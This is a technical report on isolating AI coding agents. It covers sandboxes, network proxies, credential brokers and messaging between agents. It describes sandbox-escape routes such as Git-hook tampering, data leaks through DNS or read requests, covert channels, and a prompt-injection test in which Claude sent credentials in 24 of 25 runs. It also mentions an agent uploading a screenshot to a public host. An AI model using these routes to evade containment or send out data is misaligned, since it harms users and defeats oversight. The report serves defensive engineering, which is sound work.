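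Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked.

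The evidence on confident errors is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found GPT-4.1 and Claude models giving the same wrong answers with high confidence, but it had only a dozen such cases in one comparison, and they were not statistically significantly more common than expected by chance.

Mixing models can also make a team perform worse. On a web research task, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the strong model. A weaker model added for variety may harm the team through its errors more than it helps through its independence.

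### Conventions, errors and instructions that spread

Agents that communicate can develop shared habits without anyone planning them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name. Groups settled on one name without a coordinator. They could develop a strong preference even when agents tested alone had none, and a committed minority could switch the group to another name. Such conventions are useful when agents need to agree on something like a date format, but harmful when a group settles on a bad practice.

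Style also passes between agents. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved towards its partner's usual style, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano's style changed easily. A team of different models may therefore lose some of its variety as its members talk to each other.

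Bertalanič and Fortuna model this loss mathematically. Suppose each agent reads *k* other answers in each of *t* rounds, and each answer it reads removes a fraction *α* of the remaining disagreement. The share of the original disagreement left at the end is about:

(1 − *α*)^(*k* × *t*)

If *α* is 0.1, reading four answers in each of three rounds leaves 0.9¹², or 28%, and so does reading two answers in each of six rounds. In the experiments, different combinations with the same product usually ended at similar levels of agreement, although single rounds fitted the formula less well. An engineer who wants agents to stay independent can therefore limit either how many answers they read per round or the number of rounds.

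Communication can correct errors as well as spread them. In Kim and colleagues' study, 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent runs left out information that the agent had already found, compared with 8.3% of runs with a coordinator. But the rate of significant numerical errors was higher in hybrid teams, at 26.4% compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for a single agent, as rounding errors passed from agent to agent. Hybrid teams also misunderstood messages or lost track of who was doing what in 12.4% of runs.

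An instruction can spread in the same way, including one planted by an attacker. Suppose each affected agent passes the text to *m* others, and each of those acts on it and passes it on with probability *p*. Each affected agent then affects *m* × *p* more on average. With three recipients and a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.6, and the instruction stops spreading after affecting about 2.5 agents in total. With ten recipients the average is 2, so five rounds of passing would affect about 63 agents in a large enough group. Limiting who can message whom reduces *m*, and checking incoming text reduces *p*.

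Real agents don't all respond alike, so these numbers only illustrate why a small increase in contact can have a large effect. Agents may also place extra trust in one another's summaries, which would raise *p* after the first step.

### Choosing between contact and separation

Contact helps most when agents hold different pieces of information and can work on separate parts at the same time, as in the financial analysis. Agents did about equally well in that task with a coordinator or with free exchange. When each step depends on the last, one agent with the whole history is usually better. Software repair falls between these two cases, but Kim and colleagues found no team design that beat a single agent.

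Agents judge, estimate and review better when they work separately, at least until each has committed to an answer. For the billing repair, the reviewer could receive the developer's request, the changed code and the test results, but not the first agent's explanation of why the change is right. Running the reviewer on a different model of similar quality would make shared errors less likely. If the two agents disagree, they can exchange reasons, or the developer can decide.

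The reviewer also needs the developer's decision about the final day of the trial, preferably in the developer's own words. If the first agent misunderstood that decision, a reviewer who had only the agent's summary would approve the wrong rule. Adding more reviewers with the same summary wouldn't catch the mistake.

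## How is an agent's code kept apart from the host computer?

The agent that repaired the billing program and the agent that reviewed the change both need to run the test suite. The harness runs their commands on a computer, called the host, which may also hold someone's files and passwords. Engineers can restrict these commands at several points between the harness and the host's disk.

### The path of one command

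When the model issues a command to run the tests, the harness may first check the command against a list of permission rules. The harness then has the kernel start a process, a running program with its own memory. This process is usually a shell, which starts the test runner. The test runner may then start more processes for separate groups of tests.

None of these processes can access the disk directly. To open a file, the test runner makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the process may read the file, fetches the data and returns it. Writing a file, starting a program and opening a network connection also need system calls.

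A permission rule checks only the text of a command, before the process starts. If the rule allows the test command, it allows whatever the tests do, including deleting files. Anthropic explains that an operating-system sandbox limits the running process, so it still works when a command does more than its name suggests. Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives test runners, package managers and the version-control program Git as examples.

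Where the file-access check runs also matters. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who took over the input code could also interfere with the file checks. A sandbox in the kernel avoids this because a sandboxed command can't alter the kernel's rules.

Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles the system calls made by the agent's code. With process rules or a container, the host's kernel handles them after extra checks. With gVisor, a separate program handles most of them, and with a microVM, a guest kernel handles them. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls and can use only the functions it is given.

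### Process rules on Linux and macOS

Linux offers several controls that engineers combine:

- Namespaces give a process its own version of part of the system, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network. In a network namespace with no connections, the test suite can't reach any outside address.
- Control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs can use.
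- Seccomp filters system calls by type and simple arguments. It can block new network connections, but it can't tell one file name from another, because the filter sees only the name's location in memory.
- Landlock restricts access by file and folder. A program can apply it to itself and its children without administrator rights.

Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command in new namespaces and builds the file tree the command sees. For the billing repair, it could give the command a read-only view of the disk, with the project folder writable except for selected files. According to OpenAI, Codex on Linux uses bubblewrap by default, adds a seccomp filter for the network, and keeps Landlock as a fallback.

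On macOS, a built-in framework called Seatbelt does the same job. A profile lists the operations that a process may perform, and the kernel checks each operation against it. The Mac's ordinary file tree remains visible to the process.

This difference affects what the sandbox protects. The Sandbox Runtime, Anthropic's open-source tool for wrapping programs in either mechanism, blocks writes to Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically. Anthropic says that on macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch. If the agent downloads another repository into the project folder during the session, the runtime protects that repository's hooks on macOS but not on Linux.

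A changed hook is dangerous because Git may later run it outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. InfoQ (2026) reports that several attacks on coding agents worked through files that trusted programs later used, without directly breaking the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore also blocks writes to its own settings, shell start-up files and editor configuration, even inside the project folder.

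Sandboxes usually restrict reading much less than writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer's files, including credential files that the user hasn't blocked. Vaughan (2026) notes that commands run by Codex can also see the host's processor, memory and kernel version.

Process rules add little to a program's start time, but they don't work everywhere. On Ubuntu 24.04, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. Ubuntu restricts namespaces because they let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that they otherwise couldn't, and those parts may contain flaws.

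### Containers and gVisor

A container uses the same namespaces and control groups, but it starts from an image, a packaged file tree with its own programs and libraries. The test suite can read the image and any host folders that an engineer mounts (makes visible inside the container). The developer's passwords are absent unless someone puts them there, whereas with process rules someone has to remember to block access to them.

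Containers work less well when an agent needs to run containers itself, for instance to start a test database for the billing program. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), from a company that makes container software, points out that running Docker inside a container requires extra privileges, which weaken the isolation. An engineer can instead connect the container to the host's Docker service, but the agent can then use that service to affect much more than its own container. Docker's *Architecture* recommends this arrangement only for trusted tools.

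gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When the test suite opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it in its own code, which reimplements much of Linux. It makes a smaller range of calls to the host's kernel, under a seccomp filter. A hostile program would usually need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get past the host. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses gVisor for its web assistant, Claude.ai.

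The extra step takes time. If a test suite makes two million system calls and gVisor adds two microseconds to each, the suite takes four seconds longer. That is an increase of about 7% for a suite that spends a minute calculating, but 80% for a five-second suite that mostly opens small files. The actual delay depends on the type of call and the machine.

### MicroVMs and WebAssembly

In a microVM, a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, uses the processor to keep the guest's memory separate. A small program called a monitor supplies a virtual disk and network card. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of the guest, but not of the host.

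Firecracker is a well-known microVM monitor designed for cloud servers running Linux. Docker quotes Firecracker's specification as a 125-millisecond boot with under 5 MB of memory overhead. The memory figure covers the monitor, not the guest's kernel and programs. A development environment also takes longer to get ready than a minimal guest takes to boot. Docker stresses that these figures don't describe its own product, which uses a different monitor so that it can run on macOS and Windows as well. Docker calls its product's start-up fast, but *Why MicroVMs* gives no timings.

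Starting a new microVM for each of 200 commands would add 25 seconds to a session, at 125 milliseconds per start, while using one microVM for the whole session would add only 125 milliseconds. The guests use far more memory than the monitors. A thousand microVMs with 512 MB each need 512 GB for the guests and at most 5 GB for the monitors.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for programs. Software called a runtime translates a program into machine code and confines it to its own block of memory. The program can't access files unless the runtime gives it a function for opening them. This sandbox can start very quickly because no kernel has to boot.

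The billing program's test suite would be hard to run this way, because its language, date library and database driver would all need WebAssembly versions. Docker says that agents in such sandboxes can't install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands. It also says that many of these sandboxes rely on V8, a JavaScript engine in which flaws turn up more often than in mature hypervisors. Docker sells a competing product, and the number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them. WebAssembly is a better fit for an agent that writes a short calculation and needs only the result.

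| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Flaw that would defeat it | Start-up and memory cost | What may not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Kernel, and often most readable files | A host kernel flaw or a missing rule | Close to an ordinary process | Tools that need a blocked file or service |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | A host kernel flaw or excess privileges | Small, plus disk space for the image | Building and running other containers |
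| gVisor | Host kernel, reached through gVisor | Usually a flaw in gVisor plus one in the host | No guest to boot, but slower system calls | Programs that use unsupported calls |
| MicroVM | Hardware, hypervisor and mounted folders | A flaw in the hypervisor, virtual devices or processor | For Firecracker, 125 ms and under 5 MB, plus the guest's memory | Direct use of devices such as graphics cards |
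| WebAssembly | The runtime's process and the host kernel | A runtime flaw or an overly powerful function | Small, with no kernel to boot | Most existing command-line software |

### Disposable files, snapshots and resource limits

Many sandboxes use a layered file system, in which a read-only base holds the installed software and a writable layer records every change. Deleting the writable layer discards the changes. If the base takes 2 GB and each test run writes 30 MB, 100 runs need 5 GB of disk space, compared with at least 200 GB for 100 full copies.

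A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment, so an engineer can restore it after a bad change. Some systems also save the contents of memory and can resume programs mid-task. A resumed program may have the wrong time until something corrects its clock. Two copies resumed from one snapshot can produce the same supposedly random numbers, which is dangerous if the copies use them to create passwords or encryption keys.

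Rolling back to a snapshot undoes only changes to what the snapshot captured. It can restore a deleted source file, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

Closing a sandbox doesn't necessarily delete its contents. Docker's product keeps packages, history and private files when the user stops a sandbox, and deletes them only when the user removes it. Files in a mounted project folder are on the host, so they remain even after the sandbox is removed. Docker's clone mode is safer because it mounts the original project read-only and has the agent edit a private copy. GitLab, which hosts software projects and runs agents on them, removes each job's environment when the job ends. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* treats writes to the temporary folder as low-risk because the folder lasts for only one job.

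Resource limits stop a faulty or hostile program from exhausting the host's resources. An engineer might allow the billing tests 4 GB of memory, two processors, 200 processes and ten minutes. If the tests need 5 GB, the kernel may stop them, and the agent may look for a fault in correct code. The harness should therefore report that the tests hit a limit, not only that they failed. In a capability test, a tight limit can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its skill.

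### How current products combine the layers

Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps shell commands in bubblewrap or Seatbelt, but it is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment. Users can instead run all of Claude Code inside the Sandbox Runtime. The runtime starts with tighter limits, blocking all network access and allowing writes only to a few folders it needs, so the user has to allow writes to the project folder and a connection to the model.

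Codex has three main modes. In read-only mode, it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Its usual mode for local work also allows edits in the project folder and routine commands, and full access removes the sandbox. On Windows, OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing mechanisms were unsuitable:

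- AppContainer suits programs that know in advance which files and services they need, but a coding agent may need almost any developer tool.
- Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can't work directly on the user's own project, and home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels, which rank processes by trust, would have opened the project folder to every low-trust process on the computer.

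Wiesen's design relies on access tokens, which record a Windows process's identity and rights. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the user account and at least one identity on a separate list have permission. Codex puts an invented identity on that list and gives it write access to the project folder. If the test suite tries to change a file in a private folder elsewhere, Windows refuses, even though the user has permission. The list also includes the group Everyone, so a folder that all users can change would normally remain writable.

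The first version couldn't reliably block the network, because the Windows firewall couldn't single out processes with this token. Codex now runs commands under separate Windows accounts created for the purpose. The harness can't directly start a restricted process under another account, so it starts a small runner there, and the runner creates the restricted token and launches the test suite. Setting this up requires administrator approval, and the new accounts need permission to read files that the user could already read.

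Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a microVM with its own Docker service, so the agent can start a test database without using the host's service. *Architecture* shows that whether the agent can still reach the host depends on the configuration, although *Why MicroVMs* claims that this setup leaves "no path back to the host". If the project folder is mounted directly, the agent's changes appear in the host's real files at once. Supported agents also share a writable store of saved instructions, called skills, unless the user opts out. Some connected tools run on the host as well. The microVM still protects the rest of the host, but an agent could damage the project or leave harmful instructions for another agent.

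Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which apply a single policy through different mechanisms. Microsoft lists the defaults as a process container on Windows, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. For longer jobs, MXC can run an agent in a separate Windows session under its own account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft's June announcement listed microVMs only as a future addition.

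MXC is too new to have much of a record. Origin quotes an early warning from the project that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." According to notes by dsebastien, the developers removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and released the first stable version the next day. A stable release means that developers can build on the software, but it doesn't show that the isolation has withstood attack. The notes also say that MXC's default mechanism on Windows is based on AppContainer, so some developer tools may have the compatibility problem that led OpenAI to reject AppContainer. OpenAI is nevertheless working with Microsoft on using MXC with Codex.

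### When the sandbox cannot start

When a sandbox can't start, it fails open if the agent runs without it and fails closed if the agent stops. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents both behaviors. GitLab's agent jobs, called flows, run inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime when it is available. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the flow runs without it by default and puts a warning in the job log. The sandbox's file and network restrictions then don't apply, so the job can reach any address its server can reach.

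An owner or administrator can turn on a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects can't switch it off in their configuration file. However, the setting checks for the runtime's command inside the job, and a project with its own image or set-up script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore says the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. An engineer can still limit the damage with a firewall on the server, outside the project's control.

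If the sandbox can't start for 1% of 2,000 flows a week, and the system runs those flows without it, 20 flows a week are unprotected. These flows would probably be concentrated in projects with custom images, so one project might never have a working sandbox even though the overall success rate is high.

A sandbox can also stop legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a change to the default configuration in June that stopped flows from starting in new and uncustomized projects with the sandbox on. The sandbox's network proxy didn't support a type of connection the flows needed. An organization that requires a sandbox has to test such changes and plan for outages, or staff may remove the requirement so they can resume work.

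By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, but one setting makes it exit instead. A separate setting controls what happens when the sandbox blocks a command. The model may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the user's choices, a person or another model reviews the request, or the command runs without review. An organization has to change both settings to require isolation throughout a session, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* recommends.

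Engineers can test the boundary by having the agent attempt a harmless write to a forbidden folder. The attempt has to go through the agent's own command tool. In Claude Code, a command the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox, so it may succeed even when the sandbox is working.

### Choosing a sandbox for three jobs

The developer repairing the billing program on a laptop wants the agent to use the real project and the installed tools. The main risks are accidental damage and hostile code in a downloaded package. Process rules are a reasonable choice if they allow writes only in the project folder, block credential files and fail closed. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) also suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents. If the agent will run unsupervised overnight, the developer should put the whole harness in a microVM, give it a private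 copy of the project and review the changes in the morning.

A shared cloud service runs code from customers who don't trust one another. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one flaw in it could expose every customer on the machine. OpenAI advises running workloads in isolated compute such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data. The service could therefore run each session in its own microVM, with capped resources, and delete the microVM when the session ends.

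At Firecracker's quoted figures, giving each session its own microVM adds little overhead. If a host has 256 GB available for guests of 1 GB each, 5 MB of overhead per guest reduces the maximum from 256 sessions to 254. A 125-millisecond boot adds about 0.02% to a ten-minute session. The actual memory overhead is somewhat higher, because each microVM has to hold its own kernel and cached files, which containers can share. If the cloud provider's machines don't support hardware virtualization, gVisor is a sensible alternative.

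A model being tested on whether it can find and exploit software flaws may also attack the sandbox. akingscote argues that such tests need a system of controls, and prefers nested layers, including gVisor, with monitoring throughout. Nesting helps most when the layers depend on different software. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of defeating each of two layers. If the chances are independent, it gets through both 0.25% of the time. But if the layers are containers on the same kernel, one kernel flaw can defeat both, so the chance could stay close to 5%. Even when the layers use different software, a model skilled enough to defeat one is probably more likely than average to defeat the other.

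The laboratory could use a physical machine that holds nothing valuable and run gVisor inside a virtual machine on it. It should mount no host folders, supply no real credentials and monitor the test from outside the virtual machine. The test should start only when every layer and the monitoring are working. Afterwards, the laboratory should wipe the machine and copy out only the records it needs, in simple formats, because a file the agent wrote could still do harm when a trusted program opens it elsewhere.

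## How are network access, credentials and messages restricted?

A microVM protects the host computer, but an agent inside it can still send out every file it can read if the network connection is open. The agent can also use any password in the sandbox to act on other systems. Engineers limit both risks with programs that run outside the sandbox and check what enters and leaves it.

### Six grades of network access

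The table applies six grades of access to the billing repair. Suppose the agent wants to upgrade the date library and then test its change against the company's payment service.

| Grade | What the coding agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Install any package, read any public page, call any service | Nothing is off limits |
| Filtering proxy with an allowlist | Use the listed sites, such as a package registry and the library's documentation | Search the wider web |
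| Local mirrors | Install packages that the mirror supplies | Read release notes that exist only on the web |
| Recorded or simulated services | Run the payment tests against stored or imitation replies | Get a realistic reply to a request nobody anticipated |
| No network | Edit code and run tests with the software already installed | Install or look up anything new |
| Air gap | The same, with a model that runs on the isolated equipment | Use a model hosted elsewhere |

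A proxy is a program that makes network connections on behalf of other programs. A filtering proxy refuses connections to destinations that aren't on its allowlist, which can be very short. By default, GitLab's sandboxed agents can reach only the GitLab site they work for, its agent service and the local machine. They can fetch and submit code but can't install packages from a public registry.

A local mirror is a server inside the organization that supplies copies of packages. Engineers can fill it in advance so that it needs no internet connection while the agent works, but it will lack any package they forgot. A mirror that fetches packages on demand gives the agent more choice but needs its own internet connection.

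Recorded services replay replies from an earlier session, so they cover only the requests made in that session. If the agent correctly changes the format of a payment request, the test may fail because the recording has no matching reply. A simulated service can handle more variation, but someone has to write it and keep it consistent with the real one.

Blocking network access for an agent's commands usually doesn't block the harness's connection to a hosted model. Anthropic points out that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads therefore still leave the computer. A company that can't allow that has to run the model itself.

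An air gap physically separates a system from outside networks, with no cable or wireless link between them. The model has to run on the isolated system, so it is usually an open-weight model, because companies rarely share the weights of their strongest models. People carry software updates in and results out, often on a portable drive. Someone has to check what is on the drive, because it is also a channel between the system and the outside.

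### One permitted request and one refused

Anthropic documents how the proxy in Claude Code's command sandbox works. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no direct route to the network, and the harness directs its traffic to a proxy on the host. Suppose the allowlist contains the package registry, and the agent runs a command to install the new date library:

1. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to the registry, giving its host name and port.
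2. The proxy compares the name with its lists of allowed and denied hosts, and finds it on the allowed list.
3. The proxy looks up the name's numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to certain local addresses, such as the host computer itself or the internal address from which cloud servers get their settings and credentials.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions.

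If the new library runs a script that tries to send a usage report to an unlisted host, the proxy finds no match at step 2. Depending on the settings, it refuses the connection or waits for someone to approve the host. If it refuses, the script receives an error, and Claude Code includes the host's name in the command's result so the agent can see what the sandbox blocked.

The proxy looks up a domain name only after allowing it. A lookup can reach a server that the name's owner controls, and the name itself can contain data. A sandbox that blocked connections but allowed lookups of any name could therefore still leak small amounts of data.

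Engineers who also want a full record of requests can replace Claude Code's built-in proxy with their own, which might log each request's time, session and host, and whether the proxy allowed it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the company's system for running agents on code projects. In that system, the firewall records destinations, a separate proxy records requests to the model, and a third program records tool calls. An investigator can combine these records to reconstruct what an agent did, even if the agent's own account is wrong.

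The proxy can often check only the host name. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the host name that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that a hostile program may be able to exploit this to reach unlisted hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy then handles every password and private file that passes through it.

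Some proxies also filter by type of request. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a limited mode that allows only requests meant for reading, even on permitted sites. In this mode, the billing agent could read the release notes but couldn't submit a form on the same site. This reduces leaks but doesn't stop them, because the address in a read request can contain data.

### Every permitted service adds its own reach

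GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that thinking of a permitted service as one destination is too narrow, because an agent that takes over the service gains access to whatever that service can reach. If a sandbox's allowlist contains only a package mirror, but the mirror can contact the whole internet, the sandbox is potentially two steps from it.

An agent can also cause harm through a service's ordinary functions. GitLab offers an optional allowlist of more than 100 recommended entries, mostly package registries and development sites, and warns that these could be used to send data out. One entry covers every address under Amazon's main storage domain. Anyone can rent storage there, so checking the host name wouldn't distinguish a company's storage from an attacker's.

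The chance of a takeover grows with the number of permitted services. Suppose each service has an independent 1% chance per year of containing a flaw that the agent could find and use. The chance that at least one does is 9.6% with ten services (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63.4% with 100. The 1% is an invented figure, and it would be higher for a model skilled at finding flaws. GitLab accepts that a service's extra reach hardly matters for an ordinary build job, which only downloads its packages.

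GitLab recommends four measures for a package mirror:

- Block the functions that a program installing packages never uses, such as administration and the renewal of access tokens.
- Let the mirror contact only the registries it copies from.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers or many requests for packages that don't exist.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

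Limiting the mirror's own connections does the most to shorten the attack chain. An agent that took over a mirror limited this way could reach a few registries instead of the whole internet. It could still tamper with the packages that the mirror supplies to other users, so the mirror also needs protection.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request. A credential broker keeps it outside the sandbox and attaches it to approved requests as they leave. Anthropic recommends this arrangement because the agent never has access to the credential and the broker can check and log every request.

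Claude Code can hide an access token from a sandboxed command by giving the command a meaningless placeholder, which it uses like the real token. When the command contacts a host listed for that token, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. If hostile text leads the agent to send the token anywhere else, the recipient gets only the placeholder. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, which requires a setting that Anthropic still labels experimental.

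GitHub's design gives the agent no credentials. One container holds the token for the model, and another holds the tokens for connected tools. GitHub acknowledges that this makes the agent less useful, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and other software that sit on the same machine as the secrets. As a compromise, the design shows the agent the host's files as read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones.

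A broker prevents theft of the credential, but an agent can still misuse the access the credential provides, so permissions need to be narrow. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a sandboxed command uses a limited credential to contact a Git proxy. Anthropic explains that the proxy checks this credential and the requested operation, including whether the agent is submitting changes to the permitted branch. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

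Permissions can also expire quickly. Anthropic's desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, gets a token with reduced rights for each session, and an administrator can cancel it without affecting the user's own access. An agent that uses a person's account has no separate access to cancel, and a log may not show whether the agent or the person acted.

GitLab links the two with what it calls a composite identity. When an agent tries to use a resource, both the agent and the person who instructed it must have permission, so the allowed actions are:

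*P*(session) = *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(person)

Suppose a developer can edit the billing code and read customer records, while an agent can edit the billing code and the website. When the agent works for the developer, it can only edit the billing code, because that is the only permission they share. A colleague without access to billing can't get it by using the agent. Anthropic considers the wider question of agent permissions unsettled, and suggests that the answer may combine an identity for the agent with permissions inherited from the user.

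### Limiting damage when another layer fails

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. The runs all used the same prompt, so they don't give a general failure rate.

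Any of three controls could have stopped the loss. File limits could have hidden the credentials, an allowlist could have blocked the outside address, and a broker could have given the agent a placeholder instead of the real credentials. If two of these failed, the third would still work, provided they didn't share the same flaw.

The difference is larger when an attacker takes full control of the agent. Suppose the billing agent's sandbox contains the developer's token, which is valid for 90 days and gives write access to 40 projects. An attacker who copies it can alter all 40 from another computer until the token expires or someone cancels it. With a broker that allows changes to one branch of the billing project, the attacker can alter only that branch, and only while the session lasts. The developer still has to review the branch, because the broker can't detect bad changes.

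GitHub lets the agent read project data while it runs, but stores its proposed updates until it exits. Ordinary software then checks whether each type of update is allowed, whether there are too many, and whether the text contains secrets or unwanted links. If hostile text told the agent to open 500 proposed changes and the limit were three, at most three would get through.

The broker and the proxy become valuable targets for attackers. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, while its own allowlist proxy failed. This is a reason to prefer widely used components and keep any custom code small.

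### Messages between agents

The agent that repairs the billing program and the agent that reviews it need to communicate, but they can do so from separate sandboxes. If they shared one, an attacker who controlled one agent's commands could probably interfere with the other. Connecting the sandboxes through a message service gives engineers one place to check the sender, apply limits and keep a record.

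A shared writable folder would let the agents bypass those controls. One agent could leave instructions in a file or change a script that the other runs later, and an ordinary file doesn't reliably show who wrote it. If both agents need the same code, the reviewer can receive a read-only copy.

Perot and Chen (2026) show in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* how to build most of this with gVisor. They run three assistants, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, in separate sandboxes. Each assistant has its own folder on the host for settings and saved data, which the other two cannot see.

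The agents exchange messages through a server that runs in a fourth sandbox and uses Matrix, an open chat standard. Each agent has an ordinary account without administrator rights. When OpenClaw posts a message in the chat room, the other agents and a person can read it. The room's history shows which account sent each message, although an attacker who controlled the server could falsify that history.

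All three agents use a model server in another sandbox, which runs a different model for each agent. Together, the models take up 173 GB of graphics memory on a machine with eight graphics processors. Running agents without a hosted model can therefore require substantial hardware, even when the models are much smaller than the leading ones.

Hermes Agent also has separate sandboxes for its tools. One contains its web browser, another runs the code it writes, and others collect web pages. If a hostile page took over the browser, the attacker would still have to get from the browser's sandbox into the agent's.

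Perot and Chen call their demonstration contrived, and it leaves out several controls that a real system would need. It switches off some authentication, lets agents join any room they're invited to, and has them exchange free text. It also places a GitHub token in a settings file inside PicoClaw's sandbox, where hostile text could cause the agent to reveal it. For practical use, Perot and Chen suggest keeping credentials and the program that enforces policy outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't change its own rules.

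The demonstration also shows why a strong sandbox still needs network limits. OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page but couldn't display it in the chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed gVisor's public website, so the upload did no harm. Uploading a screenshot of a customer's bill would have leaked data, even though gVisor was working as designed. A network allowlist that left out the image service would have blocked the upload.

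For the billing repair, an engineer could replace the reviewer's free text with a fixed format that allows only approval or rejection, one of ten reason codes, and a line number up to 2,000. The message service would reject anything else and identify the sender from its account, not from the message's contents.

Such a message has 2 × 10 × 2,000, or 40,000, possible values, which is about 15 bits. A free-text message of 500 plain characters can hold up to 4,000 bits, enough for detailed instructions. But a reviewer who finds an unexpected problem can't explain it with a reason code. An agent could also still hide information in its choice of codes or the timing of its messages, though limiting the number of messages reduces how much it can send. GitHub excludes covert channels from the threats its design tries to stop.

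### Blocked tools, approval requests and upkeep

Network restrictions often break legitimate work. In Claude Code's sandbox, tools that ignore the proxy settings can't connect even to permitted hosts. Anthropic says these include most database drivers and ordinary remote logins, and that Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox. Docker's own sandbox also blocks connections that don't go through its web proxy. Installing a package may fail even when the main registry is allowed, because the package may download an extra file from an unlisted site.

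Users can exempt a command from Claude Code's sandbox, but the command then runs with all of the user's access. If the command runs a script in the project folder, the agent may be able to rewrite the script first. Allowing the sandbox to reach one more host or write to one more folder is safer when that solves the problem.

The main benefit of sandboxing for users is fewer interruptions, because Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking permission. In 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure safety, and it may not hold for other companies because Anthropic doesn't say how many people or tasks it covers or how it made the comparison.

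Fewer prompts could make people more careful with those that remain. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. At that rate, users in the internal comparison would have refused 70 of every 1,000 requests without the sandbox. Sandboxing would leave 160 of those 1,000 prompts. If it removed only prompts that users would have approved, they would refuse 44% of the rest. If it removed prompts at random, about 59 commands that users would have refused would run without a prompt, though inside the sandbox. Anthropic's figures don't show which case is closer to what happened.

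The remaining prompts are often about new hosts, and each approval that a user saves makes the allowlist longer for every later session. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can instead have a second model review the hosts that a command needs and allow them for that command only. This keeps the list short, but the second model can make mistakes.

Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed domains. GitLab lets administrators enter up to 500 allowed and 500 blocked domains, and in its strict mode, projects can tighten these rules but not loosen them. Developers therefore can't add a risky site on their own, but they also have to wait for an administrator when they need a new registry. GitLab's *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* proposes showing users which connections were blocked so that they can correct the list. A blocked connection may also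 come from hostile code, so an engineer should find out why it was attempted before allowing the host.

The software that enforces the list needs testing as well. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug that left network access unrestricted when the policy allowed no domains. A user who chose the strictest setting could have had no network protection until version 0.0.16 fixed the bug. After each update, an engineer can have the agent request a harmless page from an unlisted site and check that the request fails and appears in the log.

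## How can an agent read untrusted content without obeying it?

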